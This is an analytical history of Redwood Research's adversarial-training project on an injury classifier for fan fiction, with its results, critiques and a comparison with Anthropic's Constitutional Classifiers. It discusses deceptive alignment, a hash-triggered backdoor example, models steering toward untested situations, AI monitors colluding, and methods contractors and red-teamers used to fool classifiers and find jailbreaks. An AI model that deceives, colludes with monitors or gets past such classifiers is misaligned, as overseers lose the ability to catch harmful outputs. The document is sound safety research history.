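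Filan suggested another strategy, in which the model steers the world into a situation nobody has tested and fails only there. Ziegler found this very plausible, but replied that steering the world for this purpose is already unacceptable behaviour, which the overseer should detect and stop. His answer shifts the difficulty from the search to the overseer. The story task could not test it, because the generator wrote only one sentence and had no later situation to steer towards.

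Filan quotes an example from the paper that shows why a high count of nines may not protect against steering. A model misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data, turns its input into a number beginning with 80 zero bits. Only about one input in 10²⁴ does this. The paper describes such inputs as common enough to turn up in a large deployment, but the chance of one turning up in a deployment of 300 million outputs would be negligible. The danger is much greater if somebody, or the model itself, can cause the trigger on purpose, because even 24 nines on random inputs would then offer little protection.

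### Honest mistakes

Christiano saw one deep difference between the story task and deceptive alignment. A story model that produces an injury is making an "honest mistake" and has not been biding its time. He thought this made the project less valuable, but by something more like a factor of two than a factor of 100. This was a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and he had proposed the project himself. He regarded the project as in many respects an easy version of the long-term problem, and he expected some of the gap to close as adversaries used improving machine-learning tools.

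Redwood relied on human contractors to bring some cunning into the experiment. They could write the continuation as well as the prompt, even if the generator would almost never have produced it. Ziegler told Filan that limiting them to likelier continuations would have confused them and produced less data. He also argued that a deceptive generator could suddenly start writing whatever would get past the filter, so its usual output is a poor guide to what the filter will face. On this view, the effort contractors need to fool the classifier indicates how hard it would be for the generator to do so.

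This is a sensible way to imitate a plot, but it changes which model stands for the dangerous AI. In Christiano's comparison, it is the classifier, and researchers look for inputs that make it fail. In Ziegler's argument, the generator is dangerous and the classifier guards against it. A classifier in that role can fail out of ignorance, while the AI that Christiano feared would know what it was doing.

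Models can miss injuries through ignorance, which also weakens Christiano's claim that the two tasks are both easy. In one continuation that fooled the classifier, "It's your only one!" refers to a character's hand, and the reader has to infer that the other hand is gone. Ziegler, posting as dmz in September 2022, wrote that even a model "trying its best" could fail in this way. He contrasted such failures with hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false information, which takes great skill to do but no skill to avoid.

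Redwood had seen part of this difficulty in September 2021, when it made its exception for injuries that the generator itself did not understand. In one passage, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads "A few did. And they were successful." Shlegeris took this to mean that the spells had hit Fil. Smaller language models continued the story as though nothing bad had happened to her, but the largest version of GPT-3 understood. He justified the exception partly by saying that the project concerned AI that intentionally does something bad, and a system can't intend an injury it hasn't noticed.

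But Shlegeris also saw a case for the opposite rule, because developers might want a system that does only what is obviously safe, which would need a classifier that rejects whatever it doesn't understand. He thought that getting a classifier to reliably reveal when it is confused would be an interesting project too. Even under the rule he had chosen, he did not know how often the generator had to continue as if someone were hurt before Redwood should conclude that it understood. The definition in the 2022 paper avoids this question by counting any text whose most natural reading introduces a new injury or makes an earlier one worse, whether or not the generator understood. This made the labels clearer, but it meant that injuries the generator introduced through misunderstanding counted again.

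### Superhuman systems and collusion

In the October session, someone asked how Redwood's process might generalise if it worked. Shlegeris answered that he did not think it would, meaning that nobody could apply it directly to the problems Redwood cared about. He separated the claim that the story problem resembles part of the problem of aligning superintelligence from the claim that getting better at the story problem would help. He based the second claim mainly on baselines and shared subproblems.

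He said that machine-learning researchers often report that a new technique beats an old one when the old one, used properly, would have done just as well. Redwood wanted to find out how far simple adversarial training could go before trying anything more complicated, such as relaxed adversarial training or giving the adversaries powerful AI tools. He also saw a continuum between people inventing tricks unaided and people doing so with tools, so he expected many practical details to carry over. This is a modest defence, and a good one if Redwood used the simple method well, because a badly run baseline would recreate the problem he was complaining about.

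Another questioner asked whether the project's value depended on how powerful AI was eventually built. Redwood Research answered that its work was most useful if AI systems would not collude. The more advanced methods it had in mind assume that developers can at least build systems that perform well on average in training, but systems that check one another's work could collude and perform badly without anyone noticing. Redwood thought collusion especially likely if developers could afford to train an AGI from scratch only a few times, since all the systems in use would then be similar. Separately trained systems might also collude, either because they had to communicate to be competitive or through acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other without communicating. Some people thought the techniques might work even then, but Redwood had no strong opinion.

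The story task could not provide evidence about this, because people made the final judgements and the models had no incentive to cooperate. One of Redwood's later ideas for saving computation was to make the classifier an extra output of the generator. That is harmless in a story writer, but in a deceptive system the classifier would share almost all its workings with the generator it was meant to check.

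### Alexander's reading

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, understood the project differently, as a test of whether AI learns the categories people mean to teach it. An AI that has learned not to murder might sell food laced with arsenic because it does not know that arsenic kills. Alexander expected this kind of ignorance to disappear as AI improved. He worried more about an AI that understands the world but has learned the wrong category. If none of its training examples involved children, it might learn only not to murder adults. On this reading, adversarial examples show where the AI's idea of injury differs from ours, and training on them corrects it.

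A deceptively aligned model may know precisely what people mean by murder and refrain from killing only until it can get away with it. Passing Alexander's test would therefore not resolve Christiano's main worry, though a system that misunderstands the category is also dangerous.

Alexander also raised a difficulty for Christiano's simulated opportunities. A journalist might ask a general running for president whether he will become a dictator, and the general might say he loves democracy, then win the election and seize power. Asking an agent what it would do is different from putting it in the situation, and nobody can give an AI a nuclear arsenal thousands of times to see how it behaves. A clever AI would probably recognize a fake one. Alexander thought researchers would need to alter the AI's internal workings so that it believed the situation was real, and then find a way to extract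 the truth about its plans. The injury classifier needs none of this because its input is entirely text, so a contractor can give it exactly the passage it would receive in use.

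## How the reasons for the project stood up

Redwood published its results in May 2022 and revised the paper later that year with better measurements. Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets unaided and submitted those that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased snippets from that round, and people checked the results. In the last round, contractors used a rewriting tool to help them edit injurious snippets until the classifier scored them as safe. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, leaving out enough ordinary snippets to keep the total at 166,210.

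The team first tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had designed to fool them. People found injuries in 2,447 of the snippets.

| Training data | Attack examples added | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate of the filtered generator (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | none | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| Plus unaided attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
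| Plus paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

For the failure rates in the last column, the team weighted each prompt by the average number of drafts the generator writes before the classifier accepts one. A prompt that leads to many injuries requires more drafts, and each draft gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If the classifier accepts one draft in 20, the prompt counts 20 times.

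Adversarial training appears to have cut failures from about one in 33,000 to one in 45,000, but the uncertainty intervals for the two rates overlap almost completely. Ziegler and colleagues warn that these intervals are probably too narrow, because each estimate depends on two or three snippets. Both rates amount to about four and a half nines of reliability, whereas Christiano had suggested ten to thirty.

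The baseline classifier reached this level without any adversarial training. Its reliability came mostly from a very cautious threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. About 2.4% of the unfiltered snippets contained an injury, so filtering cut the rate roughly 800-fold. Judges still preferred the filtered text about 49% of the time, so quality hardly suffered. So Christiano's claim that false positives would do little harm was right for fan fiction.

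The baseline did so well that this test had little chance of showing an improvement. The two injuries the final classifier missed were also doubtful cases. One was a remark that a man "didn't look so good" when the speaker last saw him, and the other mentioned somebody's past life. One reader suggested choosing a task in which false positives matter too, so that researchers could not rely on a cautious threshold and would have more errors to count. The team replied that this might have been wise. But it had also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where they missed many more injuries, and had found no clear difference there either.

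The second test measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. With the rewriting tool, they needed 13 minutes on average against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier classifiers, and the examples that fooled it usually fooled them too. This suggests that training fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

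Oliver Habryka, commenting on the May report, doubted that this counted as success. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that a person working unaided could not find a failure at all. The effort needed to find one had only doubled, and he guessed that the first doubling was by far the easiest. Starting from 26 minutes, it would take about twelve more doublings before a contractor needed a working year to find one failure.

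Ziegler replied that the team had made real progress on defence but that he too had hoped for more. He considered the classifier quite robust by machine learning standards, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. He added that about 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and he expected larger models to learn more from each example. He thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, since the rewriting tool seemed to speed up attacks about tenfold.

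The tenfold figure came from an informal trial with one contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. In the larger experiment for the revised paper, the tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Contractors without the tool needed well under an hour to fool the final classifier. Most of their examples were borderline, so this does not directly contradict Ziegler's guess about clear-cut failures.

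### What Redwood took back

The May report presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment substantially less likely. Several people complained that the report made the results sound better than they were, and Shlegeris recalls Holden Karnofsky's criticism as the most helpful. Redwood wrote in a note added to the top of the report that the tone had been too positive for "our somewhat weak results". In August 2022 Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

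On 17 September Ziegler, posting as dmz, published a fuller correction. He wrote that Redwood had fallen "well short" of its original target. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not eliminated the egregious ones. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to construct a passage that says outright that a man died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold.

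Another researcher, Quintin Pope, reported that GPT-3 could recognise the injury in this passage if asked to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had built the passage to fool a different model. The relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure in a model by attacking that same model. A stronger classifier might be much harder to break, but success on an example built for another model is poor evidence of that.

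Redwood did not consider the project a clear negative result, because its own choices could explain the outcome. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. It updated the model only once while collecting examples with the rewriting tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tactics. The classifier was also a small model and learned little from the examples it did get. Even with the threshold at 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although people had labelled most of them injurious.

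dmz suspected that even the doubling overstated the gain. The classifier might have learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites and to be wary of those, without getting better at recognising injuries. More frequent retraining might have forced contractors to write examples that looked like ordinary stories.

These are good reasons not to rule out adversarial training, but they also count against one of the original reasons for the project. Shlegeris had wanted it to provide a baseline for more elaborate methods, and Redwood said it had not used the simple method well enough for that. Ziegler concluded that researchers should not expect robustness in a hard setting while making many mistakes. He thought the results gave little evidence about what better work on an easier task would achieve.

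Redwood also changed its mind about the second step, training a generator that needs no filter. Christiano had been interested in both steps and unsure which was harder. In its May report, Redwood judged that the second mattered little, because its main benefit was speed, which was easier to get another way. It argued that ordinary reinforcement learning could make a generator about 99.9% reliable, and that the classifier could then run as an extra output of the same model. The filter would reject only about one draft in 1,000, so filtering would add about 0.1% to the computation. Redwood had not built such a system, and later added a note that it no longer completely stood by that part of the report.

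By September, Ziegler had a reason other than speed to train the generator. He wanted a task that only a competent model could fail, so that failures wouldn't come from misunderstanding the story. He suggested counting only vividly described injuries and making a trained generator the end product. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model that could describe one should also be able to learn not to. This would have brought the task closer to Christiano's original concern, deceptive alignment.

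Ziegler also told Filan that the team should have defined catastrophe narrowly and trained the classifier to reject a wider range of cases, as a safety margin. Instead, the team used one broad definition for both training and testing, so it counted many ambiguous sentences as failures.

### Whether it was the wrong project

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, with little success. On one standard test of image classifiers, accuracy was below 50% even with the best defence when an attacker could make barely perceptible changes to a picture. Redwood's problem was harder, because its attackers could write any text they liked. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading the literature more thoroughly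 and talking to specialists.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who advised Redwood on later work, replied that one could tell the same story about any ambitious project that failed. He said that people had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected the projects to fail. He agreed that a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he would not have treated this as a reason to avoid it. He blamed the execution, saying that Redwood could have discovered much sooner that its methods were unlikely to work, and then tried others or moved on.

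The critics answered that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem, and said they would make this clearer. They still complained that Redwood had entered a crowded field without a new idea. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives this some support, since it describes their approach as most similar to a 2019 project in which people repeatedly broke and repaired a classifier for offensive speech. The basic procedure was therefore not new, though the aim of extreme reliability was. Redwood also built a new tool for its contractors, because they found it harder to fool the classifier after the initial adversarial training.

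Steinhardt criticised the project for taking on two ambitious goals at once by letting attackers use any input and relying on human judgement to define failure. He recalled that Redwood cared mainly about the first goal and had included the second somewhat arbitrarily. Ziegler had defended the use of human judges, but after the paper the team moved to tasks that a program could check, which gave much faster results. Steinhardt advised on this work. It made less progress than they wanted, and they stopped after several months, though he thought one or two should have been enough to decide. Part of the delay came from unfamiliarity with the literature. The team once spent a few weeks stuck on a problem equivalent to a known one.

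Steinhardt was right that a project with a high chance of failure can still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough, and Christiano had argued that this project's success would be. But a project that is likely to fail needs an early test to show whether to continue, and the 2021 case for this one did not include such a test.

Shlegeris reached a similar view in the 2026 podcast with Greenblatt, where he said that the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He wished Redwood had assumed that its first machine-learning paper would be poor and had chosen a project where that would do little harm. He would have preferred to start with a one-month project that produced something tangible, so that the team could go through the whole process once and learn from it. He said that so little safety research was under way in 2021 that Redwood could have found many small, useful things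 to do. Instead, the entire technical staff worked on the injury classifier for about six months while Redwood was hiring, and a team of four then finished it.

Although a one-month project could not have pursued ten nines of reliability, it could have shown how much a cautious threshold achieves without adversarial training, and so how little room it left for improvement on ordinary stories. That would have been useful to know before hiring people to write thousands of attacks.

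Shlegeris also explained why the first report was too positive, though he was not closely involved in its release and did not remember every detail. Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work and was competing for staff with Anthropic, then a new AI company. He felt pressure "to project strength", which he now considers a mistake. He thinks Redwood should have relied on high standards of accuracy to attract people who care about them. In late 2021, well before the paper appeared, Redwood decided that the project had gone well and that it could divide its staff between adversarial training and interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Shlegeris now calls that judgement a little premature.

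### The classifiers that came later

In 2021, Shlegeris hoped that Redwood's techniques might be early steps towards the ones researchers would eventually use. Laboratories now protect their models with classifiers, some of which look much like Redwood's. Anthropic's are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against people who try to get a model to help them make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The defence is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

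The developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses it to write many examples of both, and the classifiers train on these. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another scores the model's answer as each word appears and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. The attackers did extract some harmful information, and this version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated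 test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These figures are not comparable with Redwood's 26 minutes. Redwood counted a single injurious sentence as a failure, while an attacker on Anthropic's system needed detailed answers to ten questions. Redwood's contractors could also watch the classifier's score change as they edited, and Shlegeris noted that real attackers usually can't. By Redwood's original standard, a 95% refusal rate on deliberate attacks is little more than one nine (90%) of reliability. Anthropic accepted some leaks because it thought a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. That reasoning would not apply in the situation Christiano had in mind, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

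Anthropic could not be as cautious as Redwood, because people who ask ordinary chemistry questions notice when they are refused. Much of the work between Anthropic's two versions went into reducing false positives, which Christiano had expected to be tolerable.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that uses less compute and that its developers consider robust enough against universal jailbreaks for everyday use. The system judges each answer together with the conversation that produced it, and sends only flagged material to a classifier that needs more compute. It also uses probes, which are small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity. These resemble Redwood's 2022 suggestion of running the classifier as an extra output of the generator, and they support Redwood's view that developers can make filtering use little compute. But *Constitutional Classifiers++*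 also proposes training the model itself to resist some attacks, so filtering has not made that kind of training irrelevant. OpenAI also filters in stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology.

Redwood's project seems to have had little to do with any of this. Shlegeris says he asked Ethan Perez, who jointly supervised Anthropic's 2025 paper, whether Redwood's work had helped, and was told it had not been very influential. The report is second-hand, but Shlegeris had good reason to prefer a different answer. Anthropic's researchers knew about the work. Ziegler and colleagues thank Perez, Jan Leike, Jared Kaplan and Sam Bowman for reading drafts, and all four co-wrote the 2025 paper.

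Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed why the methods had not spread. Shlegeris thought the main difference was that Redwood had used "a dumb and fake definition of failure" and had not thought of language models as systems that answer questions. Greenblatt pointed out that developers now generate most of their attack data with language models, while Redwood paid people to write it. He had the impression that Anthropic's simpler methods had worked well enough that nobody needed a tool like Redwood's. He thought Redwood could perhaps have written something like the constitutional classifiers paper itself in 2022 or 2023, and that it might have been "a huge win". On that view, Redwood had found a useful kind of system early but tested it on a task that gave nobody a reason to adopt it.

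Christiano's hope for large adversarial evaluation departments has come partly true. Anthropic has a Safeguards Research Team, and its 2025 paper lists about 40 authors, a few of them from outside the company. The team pays outsiders to attack its systems and uses language models to generate more attacks. It also found that one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

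Those attackers were looking for ways people could misuse a model, whereas Christiano wanted his departments to catch models that do harm deliberately. The closest thing Shlegeris and Greenblatt mention is a series of auditing games at Anthropic, in which researchers try to find a problem that colleagues have planted in a model. Greenblatt noted that fairly shallow methods had been enough so far. Sharma and colleagues say that developers could extend their constitution to cover misaligned models, and cite a 2023 paper led by Greenblatt on that point, but their tests concern weapons. In the podcast, Greenblatt still listed training a hard-to-fool monitor that reliably spots egregious safety violations by AI systems as something "someone should do".
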